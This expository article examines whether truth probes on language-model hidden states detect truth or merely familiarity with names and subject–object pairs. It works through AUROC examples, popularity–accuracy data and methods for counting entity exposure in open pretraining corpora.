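# Familiarity and pretraining frequency as confounds in truth probing of language models

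## What does a truth probe measure, and what counts as familiarity?

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and predicts whether a statement, or an answer the model has just produced, is true. Training the probe does not change the model. Researchers are interested in such probes because language models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, which makes errors hard to spot from the wording. If the model's internal state differs in some regular way between true and false sentences, a probe could catch errors that a reader would miss.

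True sentences also tend to differ from false ones in ways other than truth. A language model learns from a very large body of text, its pretraining data, in which true facts and famous names usually appear more often than false claims and obscure names. Familiarity is the effect of this exposure on the model's internal state, and a probe may score well by detecting it rather than truth. This makes familiarity a confound, a variable that changes along with the one being studied and can be mistaken for it.

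### Hidden states and layers

A language model cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes a token's vector from its current value and the vectors of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to assign a probability to every possible next token. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used two open models from Meta, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, both with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state.

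Information in these models flows only forward along the sentence. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with "The earth is round". The vector for "The" contains no information about the later words, while the vector for "round" can draw on the whole sentence. So if the model computes anything about the truth of the whole statement, researchers should probe for it at the end of the sentence.

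In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran a model on a prompt that ended with a true sentence, "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and stored the model's hidden states. Then they ran it on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", replacing one hidden state at a time with the stored one. Replacing states at the end of the sentence and its closing punctuation moved the model's output from FALSE towards TRUE, which suggests that those positions hold information about the full statement.

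### Training a probe

The first step is to collect labelled sentences. Marks and Tegmark's best-known set uses the template "The city of [city] is in [country]". Each city appears in one true sentence and one false one, and they drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true sentences. Otherwise, a probe could have learned that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

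Next, the experimenter runs every sentence through the model and saves one hidden state per sentence, typically the vector of the full stop at some chosen layer. Call the vector for sentence $i$ $h_i$, and let its label $y_i$ be 1 for true and 0 for false. It is usual to subtract the average vector $\mu$ of the training sentences first. A logistic-regression probe then gives each sentence a probability of being true,

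$$p_i = \sigma\big(w^\top (h_i - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training looks for the vector $w$ that makes the loss as small as possible:

$$L(w) = -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big].$$

The loss grows when the probe assigns a low probability to a true sentence or a high probability to a false one. Researchers call the fitted $w$ a truth direction because a sentence's score depends only on how far its hidden state lies along $w$.

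The difference-of-means probe needs no fitting at all. It takes the average vector of the true sentences and subtracts the average vector of the false ones:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \theta^\top (h - \mu).$$

A truth probe needs very little labelled data or computation. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes a version that uses fifty labelled examples and scores a new case with a single dot product.

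Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions if the hidden states also vary along a second feature that has nothing to do with truth but whose direction overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts $w$ away from the second feature to separate the classes better, so $w$ no longer points along the truth direction. The difference of means still does, because the second feature averages out. For test sentences drawn from the same source as the training set, Marks and Tegmark recover the better boundary by replacing $\theta^\top h$ with $\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors around their own class averages.

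The second feature averages out only if it is unrelated to the labels. If the true sentences are also more familiar on average, the difference in familiarity becomes part of $\theta$, and logistic regression is likely to use it too because it helps predict the labels.

The last step is to score sentences that played no part in training. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

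$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^{+} = s^{-}).$$

Four scores from Azaria and Mitchell show how AUROC is calculated. Their probe gave the true sentences "The world is round and rotates" a score of 0.62 and "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" a score of 0.05. It gave the false sentences "The sun protects Earth from heat" a score of 0.38 and "The Earth is flat" a score of 0.03. The true sentence scores higher in three of the four possible true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value near 0 means the probe separates the two classes almost perfectly but scores false sentences higher than true ones.

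Accuracy depends on a cut-off and AUROC does not, so a badly placed cut-off can lower accuracy without changing AUROC. Azaria and Mitchell also tested their probe on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated. At one layer the AUROC was 0.76, but the probe classified only 64% of the sentences correctly, because its scores were generally high and it labelled most sentences true. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%.

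### The early probing studies

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Azaria and Mitchell later used probing to study truthfulness in language models. They argued that a model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true to predict what follows. For example, a remark about past misconceptions becomes more likely after "The sun orbits the Earth". They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a small neural network on five topics, and tested it on the sixth. At each model's best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. OPT-6.7b did little better than chance when asked directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

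The probe's accuracy varied considerably by topic. On LLaMA2-7b, it was 92% for cities and 69% for chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell guessed that the pretraining data contained a lot about cities and companies and less about elements and most animals. If they are right, the model may have learned more facts about cities, giving the probe more truth to detect, or the probe may be detecting how much the pretraining data covered each topic.

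Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and also tested the probes on sentences negated with "not". Probes that classified 81 to 83% of scientific facts correctly classified only 37 to 41% of negated versions of such facts correctly, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53 and 60%. They concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere.

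Marks and Tegmark responded with cleaner data and a stronger claim, that large enough models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a line. Their best evidence is that probes trained only on comparisons between numbers ("sixty-one is larger than fifty-four") classified Spanish–English word translations with more than 95% accuracy in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. A number comparison involves the same two numbers whether it is true or false, so it is hard to see how training on it could make a probe detect familiar pairings.

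Later work found that how well a probe generalizes depends on its training data and the layer it reads. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic-regression probe on a single question set. Its accuracy was 82% on that set but 54% on eight others; training on more than 40 datasets brought accuracy on unseen kinds of task to about 70%. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain city sentences at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on plain sentences but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, they worked on both. Levinstein and Herrmann had probed late layers, though, so depth alone does not explain their result.

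Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that a model can contain both general and narrow truth directions. In Llama-3.3-70B, their probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but their AUROC fell to about 0.55 when the model gave a false answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all these domains together did well on each of them, so the failure to transfer did not show that the model lacked a general direction.

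### Five things that are easily run together

Three examples help distinguish what a probe might be detecting. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the first two. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu but made his career in Chicago, and "Obama" and "Chicago" occur together so often that a model may name Chicago as his birthplace. Brenda Johnston is little known, and a model with no relevant knowledge may produce "Portland". We can add a third example, a made-up person called Dorvan Kelstrey.

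**The claim is true.** This depends on the world, not on any model. The sentence that gives Brenda Johnston's real birthplace is as true as the one that says Obama was born in Honolulu.

**The model has learned it.** A probe cannot recover Johnston's birthplace from a model whose training data never included it. Even when a model has stored a fact, a truth probe may not work. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-layer toy model trained on data in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps but began to separate true statements from false ones linearly only much later.

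Entity familiarity is how strongly a model's internal state marks a name as one that appeared in its training data. "Barack Obama" is highly familiar, whatever the rest of the sentence claims. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) treats entity familiarity as a signal that a probe can read from hidden states, and examines whether it comes in degrees. It differs from exposure, which is the number of times a name occurred in the pretraining text.

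Developers rarely publish a model's pretraining text, so researchers often have to infer what it contained. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) chose their sentences so that they could make this inference. The text very probably mentioned Bikini Bottom, the cartoon city in the Pacific, and very probably did not mention "Norminsk", a city they generated.

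**The subject–object pair is familiar.** Pair familiarity is how strongly the model associates a subject with an object, whether or not the claim linking them is true. Obama–Honolulu and Obama–Chicago are both familiar pairs. Marks and Tegmark name "close association" as a feature that a model might represent instead of truth. This would also explain why some probes fail on negation, since adding "not" reverses a sentence's truth without changing how familiar the pair is.

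**The wording is probable.** A model assigns any string of words a probability, which depends on its length and how common the words are. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability thousands of times higher than "The world is round and rotates", but Azaria and Mitchell's probe still scored the true sentence higher. Wording did affect the probe's scores in other cases. It gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" 0.99, but only 0.05 when "basketball player" was replaced with the rare synonym "basketeer".

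| Sentence | True? | Has the model learned the birthplace? | Name | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama was born in Honolulu | yes | yes | familiar | familiar |
| Barack Obama was born in Chicago | no | yes | familiar | familiar |
| Brenda Johnston was born in (her real birthplace) | yes | probably not | unfamiliar | unfamiliar |
| Brenda Johnston was born in Portland | no | probably not | unfamiliar | unfamiliar |
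| Dorvan Kelstrey was born in Honolulu | no such person | there is none | unfamiliar | unfamiliar |

Probable wording has no column because it changes with the phrasing. Marks and Tegmark tested this rival explanation more directly than any other. They built a dataset of non-factual text in which the last token was either the most likely continuation or the 100th most likely, and trained probes to distinguish the two. Those probes did worse than chance on datasets where true sentences are less probable than false ones, such as negated sentences about cities. Probability alone therefore does not explain what their truth probes detect.

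Text probability was harder to dismiss as an explanation when researchers added probe directions to LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states while it judged false translations. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepts false sentences as confidently as true ones. A difference-of-means direction from the city sentences and their negations scored 0.85, and the direction from the non-factual text scored 0.70. Truth and text probability correlate at 0.95 in the test set.

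A two-way probe has to place the Dorvan Kelstrey example in the table's last row on a scale from true to false, with no option for neither. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for three labels (true, false and neither) and reports that truth and falsehood are not simple opposites inside the sixteen models it covers.

A probe should score the first sentence high and the fourth low, but all five explanations on the list predict that result, so it can't distinguish between them. The second and third rows are more informative because familiarity and truth predict opposite scores there. Levinstein and Herrmann would add other candidates to the list, such as "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". Marks and Tegmark concede that simple, uncontroversial sentences cannot separate truth from common belief.

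### Statement labels and correctness labels

What a truth probe measures depends partly on the labels used to train it. A statement label records whether a sentence is true, so "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" is labeled false for every model. A correctness label records whether the model's own answer to a question was right, so it can vary between models. If one model answers that Obama was born in Honolulu and another answers Chicago, only the first is labeled correct. Poulis and colleagues call these two targets input-truth and output-truth. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude question answering from their definition of truth.

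Cheang and colleagues, for example, made correctness labels using facts from the database Wikidata. They turned each fact into an unfinished sentence, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", let the model complete it with its most likely words, and compared the result with the recorded answer. LLaMA-3-8B got 3,506 of 12,293 right.

Familiarity can correlate with a probe's labels in different ways, depending on what the labels record. In Marks and Tegmark's city set, every city appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one, so the familiarity of the city's name doesn't help predict the label. The familiarity of the city-country pair does help, because texts mention Sevastopol with Ukraine far more often than Baghdad with China. When labels record whether the model answered a question correctly, the name alone is informative. Models are more often correct about well-known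 subjects, so a probe that detected only how well known a subject is would beat chance.

A probe's result also depends on which token supplies the hidden state. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) compares several positions and finds that error detection works best at the tokens that contain the answer. Some earlier probes read the last token of the question, before the model had produced an answer. A probe at that position gives the same score whether the model then answers "Honolulu" or "Chicago".

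## How can a probe score well without tracking truth?

Suppose a model answers 2,000 questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. It gets 80% of the famous questions right and 10% of the obscure ones. A score that equals 1 for famous subjects and 0 for obscure ones ignores the model's answer, yet it detects correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.85.

### Correctness labels

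These are the counts behind that figure:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous subjects (score 1) | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Obscure subjects (score 0) | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

A rule that accepts every answer about a famous subject accepts 800 of the 900 right answers, a true-positive rate of 0.889, and 200 of the 1,100 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 0.182.

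AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 900 × 1,100 = 990,000 pairs:

- In 800 × 900 = 720,000 pairs, the right answer is about a famous subject and the wrong one about an obscure subject, so the right answer scores higher.
- In 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs, both subjects are famous and the scores tie.
- In 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs, both subjects are obscure and the scores tie.
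- In 100 × 200 = 20,000 pairs, only the wrong answer is about a famous subject, so the right answer scores lower.

Ties count half, which gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{720{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2}(160{,}000 + 90{,}000)}{990{,}000} = \frac{845{,}000}{990{,}000} \approx 0.854.$$

The result equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.889 - 0.182)$, a formula that works for any score with only two values. Within the famous group, every answer scores 1, so all 160,000 pairs tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The AUROC is also 0.5 within the obscure group, where every answer scores 0.

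Training pushes a probe towards scoring answers by how famous their subjects are. If a logistic-regression probe assigned every answer a probability of 0.45, the overall success rate, its average loss would be 0.69. Assigning 0.8 to answers about famous subjects and 0.1 to answers about obscure ones would reduce the loss to 0.41, even though the probe still could not tell a right answer from a wrong one about the same subject.

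For two groups of any size, let $q$ be the share of questions about famous subjects, $a$ and $b$ the model's accuracy on famous and obscure subjects, and $p = qa + (1-q)b$ its overall accuracy. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q(1-q)(a-b)}{2p(1-p)}.$$

If the model is equally accurate on both groups, the score is no better than guessing. Raising the share of famous questions from 50% to 90% also lowers the AUROC to 0.66, although neither the model nor the score changes.

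*The Detectability Gap* (2026) points out that when two kinds of wrong answer are compared with the same set of right answers, the overall AUROC is the average of their separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of errors of each kind. In the example, the score has an AUROC of 0.94 against the 900 wrong answers about obscure subjects but only 0.44 against the 200 about famous ones, so the obscure errors dominate the average. If the errors were split evenly, the overall AUROC would be 0.69.

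Like fame, dates can let a probe score well without tracking truth. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in benchmarks that combine easy questions about the period a model's training data covers with questions about later events. Almost all the correct answers concern the earlier period, so a probe could do well just by detecting whether a question mentions 2025.

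### How strongly does popularity predict accuracy?

The 80% and 10% in the example are made up, but some measured gaps are nearly as large. Cheang and colleagues sorted the subjects of their questions into three bins by monthly Wikipedia page views. LLaMA-3-8B answered 5% of questions correctly in the lowest bin and 52% in the highest. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* reports a wider gap for Bielik-11B, a Polish model, on questions about Polish people and places. The model's accuracy rose from 6% for the least-viewed tenth of entities to 68% for the most-viewed tenth.

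Larger and more recent models still do better on popular subjects in most of these comparisons. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They divided each category by popularity into a head, a torso and a tail, each accounting for a third of the category's page views. An automatic checker split each response into single claims and looked for support on the entity's Wikipedia page. It found support for 74–88% of GPT-5's claims about head entities, depending on the category, and 50–63% of its claims about tail entities. The share fell further for two much smaller models, from 53–72% to 25–43% for Llama-3-8B and from 58–74% to 27–42% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

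Part of this gap may come from the checker, which counts a true claim about a rare river as unsupported if the river's Wikipedia page leaves it out. When Braslavski and colleagues added Wikipedia search results to the evidence, GPT-5's gap on rivers narrowed from 24 points to 13. But most of the change came from a lower score on famous rivers, so the extra evidence may also have made the checker less accurate.

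A model can have stored a rare fact and still fail to answer questions about it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that preceded it in the source. Google's Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning first, it could answer questions about 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Letting it reason first narrowed the gap to 12.5 points. Some wrong answers about obscure subjects therefore involve facts the model has stored, but correctness labels don't distinguish these from answers about facts it never learned.

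The relationship between popularity and accuracy can also weaken or reverse when a model chooses what to say. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list everything they knew about an entity, or return an empty list if they knew nothing. They measured an entity's popularity by its number of Wikidata statements and checked the models' claims against reference texts. From the least to the most popular group, the share of supported claims rose from 37.4% to 42.8% to 48.0% for DeepSeek V3.2, but fell from 69.0% to 64.2% to 62.2% for GPT-5.4. Llama 4 Scout stayed between 43% and 46%. GPT-5.4 did cover more of the known facts about popular entities, and it may say little about obscure ones unless it is fairly sure. In a separate test, it returned an empty list for 32 out of 100 people.

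The next table applies the formula above to these figures. It assumes that the less and more popular groups have equal numbers of cases and that a case's score depends only on its group.

| Model and measure | Less popular | More popular | AUROC from popularity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 80% | 0.85 |
| Bielik-11B, answers about Polish entities | 6% | 68% | 0.83 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, completed Wikidata facts | 5% | 52% | 0.79 |
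| Gemini-3-Pro, recall of encoded facts | 63.3% | 84.6% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5, claims about rivers | 50% | 74% | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, freely listed facts | 37.4% | 48.0% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4, freely listed facts | 69.0% | 62.2% | 0.46 |

The rows use different tasks and definitions of popularity, so they do not rank the models. They also compare extremes of popularity, which would usually be less predictive in a question set with many subjects of middling popularity. But page views are only a rough guide to what a model has read. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* found that a familiarity score taken from the hidden state before the model answered still helped predict errors after accounting for page views and topic. A probe with access to that signal could do better than page views alone without any information about the answer.

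Refusals also complicate the labels. In the Polish study, Gemma-4-12B often declined to answer, and the automatic judge marked about 88% of its refusals as correct, so the model seemed about equally accurate at every level of popularity. Among the questions it answered, accuracy rose from 0 in the least popular tenth to 0.25 in the most popular. Familiarity is therefore most useful as a shortcut when a model has to answer every question, as it did when Cheang and colleagues collected their data.

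### Statement labels

With statement labels, the experimenter can choose which true and false sentences to use. The usual precaution is to use each subject once with the right object and once with a wrong one, as Marks and Tegmark do in their city dataset. Any score that depends only on the subject then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

How familiar the pair is remains informative. Here is a small example with invented counts of how often each city and country occur together in the training text:

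| Sentence | True? | Is the city familiar? | Times the pair occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | very | 10,000 |
| Paris is in Poland | no | very | 300 |
| Gorzów is in Poland | yes | slightly | 50 |
| Gorzów is in France | no | slightly | 0 |

There are four ways to match a true sentence with a false one. If the score is the familiarity of the city alone, the true sentence scores higher in one match, lower in one and the same in two, so the AUROC is 0.5. If the score is the pair count, the true sentence scores higher in three of the four matches, so the AUROC is 0.75. The true sentence about Gorzów scores lower than the false one about Paris because Gorzów is paired with Poland less often than Paris is.

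Dividing each count by the city's total across the two countries removes the exception. The true sentences then score 0.97 and 1.00, and the false ones score 0.03 and 0. This raises the AUROC to 1.0, even though the calculation uses only how often words appear together.

A true pairing of city and country tends to appear in text more often than a false one. People write about Paris and France together largely because Paris is in France. Balancing how often each city and country appears in true and false statements therefore does not remove the confound. In Marks and Tegmark's city sentences, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the sentence. Adding "not" to each sentence changed the correlation to −0.63, because the model still gave "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in".

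Some evidence suggests that models represent this kind of association. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false city sentences separated in one direction and their negated versions in the opposite direction. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. They suggest that the early layers represent something like "close association" and that a more general feature closer to truth becomes prominent later. If so, a probe trained only on city sentences without negation could rely on either feature and get nearly the same score.

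Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, examined how much of a probe's accuracy depends on the false sentences being implausible. They started from Azaria and Mitchell's true–false sentences. Most of the false ones came from random substitution, which produced sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio and colleagues replaced these with more plausible falsehoods, measuring plausibility by the model's perplexity, which is lower for text that is more likely under the model. They accepted a false sentence only if its perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one, and they dropped facts whose true version did not rank among the most plausible tenth of the options.

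Probes of layer 16 of LLaMA2-7b, trained on the original sentences, averaged 83% accuracy on the original versions of five topics and 74% on the more plausible versions. Accuracy fell only from 92% to 89% on cities, but from 79% to 58% on animals. Training on the new sentences brought the five-topic average to 77%. Implausible pairings therefore explain some of the original accuracy but probably not most of it, at least for cities.

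However, perplexity is an imperfect proxy for familiarity. Servedio and colleagues note that models often give similar perplexity to seen and unseen sentences, so matching true and false sentences on perplexity does not guarantee that they were equally common in training.

In a harder test, Servedio and colleagues sampled ten of the model's answers to each trivia question and kept only the questions where about half were right. Each remaining question supplied both true and false sentences, all based on answers the model had produced. Probes trained and tested on these sentences averaged only 59% accuracy at LLaMA2-7b's best layer. We would expect this drop if earlier probes relied on familiar pairs, but the model also answered these questions inconsistently, so it may have had no settled answer for a probe to detect.

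### True and false sentences about different subjects

Some datasets don't even balance subjects between true and false sentences. An experimenter might take true sentences from encyclopedia articles about well-known people and have a model generate false ones about people unfamiliar to it. Suppose 90% of the true sentences concern familiar names but only 20% of the false ones do. A score that depends only on whether the name is familiar then has an AUROC of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.9 - 0.2) = 0.85$, the same as in the worked example. Here, though, the model's accuracy doesn't affect the result, because the experimenter's choice of sentences created the correlation between familiarity and truth.

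Invented names in a set of questions create a similar imbalance, since any factual answer about them is wrong. Giordano and Razniewski report that Llama 4 Scout listed facts for 91 of 100 nonexistent entities, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and GPT-5.4 for 22. If a test set includes such answers, a probe can correctly classify them as false just by detecting that the names are unfamiliar.

A probe can also score well by detecting differences in the prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected true answers from models acting as a helpful assistant and false answers from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The opening instructions alone were enough to predict every label, and the training data of several earlier lie detectors had the same flaw. When the researchers placed both true and false answers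 after the character's instructions, many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed.

They then built three tests that reversed the usual correlation between truth and another property. In one, worked examples in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, which made the false answer more probable than the true one. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts plus answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three. The hidden states therefore contained a signal that tracked truth in all three tests, and the earlier probes had missed it largely because of their training data.

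Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text can expose this kind of flaw. *PARALLAX* (2026) did this for high-scoring hallucination detectors on Llama-3.3-70B. One detector, DRIFT, had an AUROC above 0.85 on the HaluEval and MedHallu benchmarks, but a classifier using only a numerical summary of the text scored higher on both. DRIFT's scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that it detected anything beyond the wording.

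### Where the explanations disagree

Three kinds of sentence should distinguish a probe that detects familiarity from one that detects truth. The table lists familiarity with the name and familiarity with the pair separately because balanced statement sets remove only familiarity with the name.

| Test sentence | Probe detecting name familiarity | Probe detecting pair familiarity | Probe detecting truth |
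|---|---|---|---|
| Famous falsehood: "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" | high | high | low |
| Invented name: "Dorvan Kelstrey was born in Honolulu" | low | low | no clear prediction; should not depend on the city named |
| Rare truth: Brenda Johnston's real birthplace | low | low | high, if the model has learned it |

The most useful falsehoods for testing a probe pair things that often appear together, but in a relation that texts do not assert, as with the wrong answers that Cheang and colleagues call associated hallucinations. "Barack Obama was born in Oslo" is less useful. It would fool a probe that detects the name but not one that detects the pair, because Obama is linked much more weakly to Oslo than to Chicago. Widespread myths are also less useful. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the "truth" that models encode as consistency with most of the training examples, so a probe that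 detects truth in this sense will also score a myth high if the myth appears in the training data more often than its correction.

If an experimenter labels every claim about an invented person, such as Dorvan Kelstrey, as false, a probe that detects name familiarity will look accurate. Varying the city in the claim avoids this problem, because a probe that detects truth should score Honolulu and Portland the same for someone who does not exist.

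A low score for a rare truth could mean that the probe detects familiarity or that the model never learned the fact. The second explanation is a serious possibility for the open models that researchers can probe. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, the smallest Gemma3 model, with 1 billion parameters, had not encoded 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version had not encoded 23%. A fair test therefore needs separate evidence that the model has stored each rare fact, such as its ability to complete the original passage.

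## How is exposure measured, and what does it change inside the model?

To test a probe on rare facts, researchers need to know which facts were rare in the model's training text. They can count how often a fact appears only if the developer has published that text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models as Dolma and OLMo-mix. The Pile, which was used to train the older Pythia models, is also open. Meta has not released the training text of its Llama models, which many probing studies use, so researchers estimate exposure from proxies such as Wikipedia page views.

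### Counting names in open corpora

Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so researchers build an index first. The tool introduced by *Infini-gram* (2024) sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the sorted list, and the tool gets the count by finding the first and the last. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) reports that a query takes about thirty milliseconds. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) built a different kind of index for Dolma, an 11-terabyte text corpus. Counting 100 entities took 20 minutes with the index and 20 hours without it. About two thirds of the English names they checked occurred fewer than 1,000 times, and only about 5% occurred more than 100,000 times.

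Both indexes match exact strings, so a count is too low if the text contains the phrase with different punctuation or a line break in the middle. A failed query returns nothing, which looks like a count of zero, so Nik Khah starts every batch with a query for the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*, which are certainly in the corpus.

*Counting Clues* (2025) describes further limits of infini-gram. Capital letters and leading spaces change the tokens, so a search has to combine several spellings, at most four at a time. The tool finds two terms together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other. It estimates the joint count if either term occurs more than 500,000 times, so pair counts for very famous subjects are often approximate.

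Counts of names can also be too high, because different things share names. "Buffalo" is a city, an animal and a football team. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) avoided this by labelling entities instead of searching for strings. They attached a Wikidata identifier to every mention they could resolve in English Wikipedia, about 400 million in all. Editors' hyperlinks identify some mentions, an entity-linking program identifies others from their context, and another program works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to.

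They then compared their labels with string search on 1,000 entities, using a language model to judge whether each retrieved passage mentioned the right one. The labels found more correct passages than string search for 66–80% of entities, depending on the type of search. More than 97% of the passages retrieved with the labels were correct, compared with 84% for string search using only the main name and 27% for string search that ignored capitalization and included every Wikidata alias. Adding aliases is the usual way to avoid undercounting, but here it introduced more errors than it fixed. He and colleagues add up the counts for all of an entity's aliases, so some of their totals are probably too high.

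Labelling takes a lot of computation, though. Gottesman and colleagues needed five days on eight high-end graphics processors to label 3.6 billion tokens. At that rate, the same processors would take about 28 years to label the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the latest OLMo models.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, ran a simpler entity linker on the Pile and on a tenth of OLMo-mix. They tested whether accuracy depends on how often an entity appears or on how often the particular name in the question appears. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Both frequencies correlated weakly with Pythia-12B's accuracy, at 0.14 for entity frequency after controlling for name frequency and 0.07 for name frequency after controlling for entity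 frequency.

The linker missed many names altogether. A count of zero might mean only that it had failed, so Nishida and colleagues dropped those cases, leaving 4,284 of their 30,560 combinations of a fact and a name in the analysis of the Pile. The excluded 86% probably include most of the rarest names, which a test of rare facts would need.

The relevant measure of pair familiarity is how often the subject and object occur together. Gottesman and colleagues trained their own models on the labelled text and asked them questions about entities. The number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy better than page views or the number of passages mentioning either one alone.

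### How good are page views as a stand-in?

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) made the most direct check of page views. They used infini-gram to index all 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text and counted mentions of 2,000 entities of five types. To avoid inflated counts, they had GPT-4.1 remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States. They compared the counts with Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to the end of 2024 using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

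| Correlation with exposure | All 400 entities per type | 200 rarest | 200 most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views, people | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Page views, locations | 0.83 | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| Page views, organizations | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Page views, art | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Page views, products | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Page views, average | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B's own comparisons, average | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

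The average of 0.76 is less impressive than it looks. Mozafari and colleagues sampled 5,000 entities of each type, sorted them by exposure, and kept only the 200 rarest and the 200 most common. The 4,600 in between played no part. Three quarters of the variation in rank then lies between the two groups and only a quarter within them. If page views place every common entity above every rare one, the overall correlation is

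$$r_{\text{all}} = \frac{3}{4} + \frac{r_{\text{rare}} + r_{\text{common}}}{8},$$

where $r_{\text{rare}}$ and $r_{\text{common}}$ are the correlations within the groups. A measure that sorted entities into the right group and then ranked them at random would therefore score 0.75. For people, the formula gives 0.75 + (0.003 + 0.557)/8 = 0.82, the same as the measured value. So page views can tell famous people from obscure ones almost perfectly, but they give no information about which obscure people the model has read more about.

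Selecting extremes may also have lowered the correlations within each group. The 200 rarest entities out of 5,000 may differ little in exposure, so small counting errors could change their order. Page views might correlate more strongly with exposure across a wider range of uncommon names.

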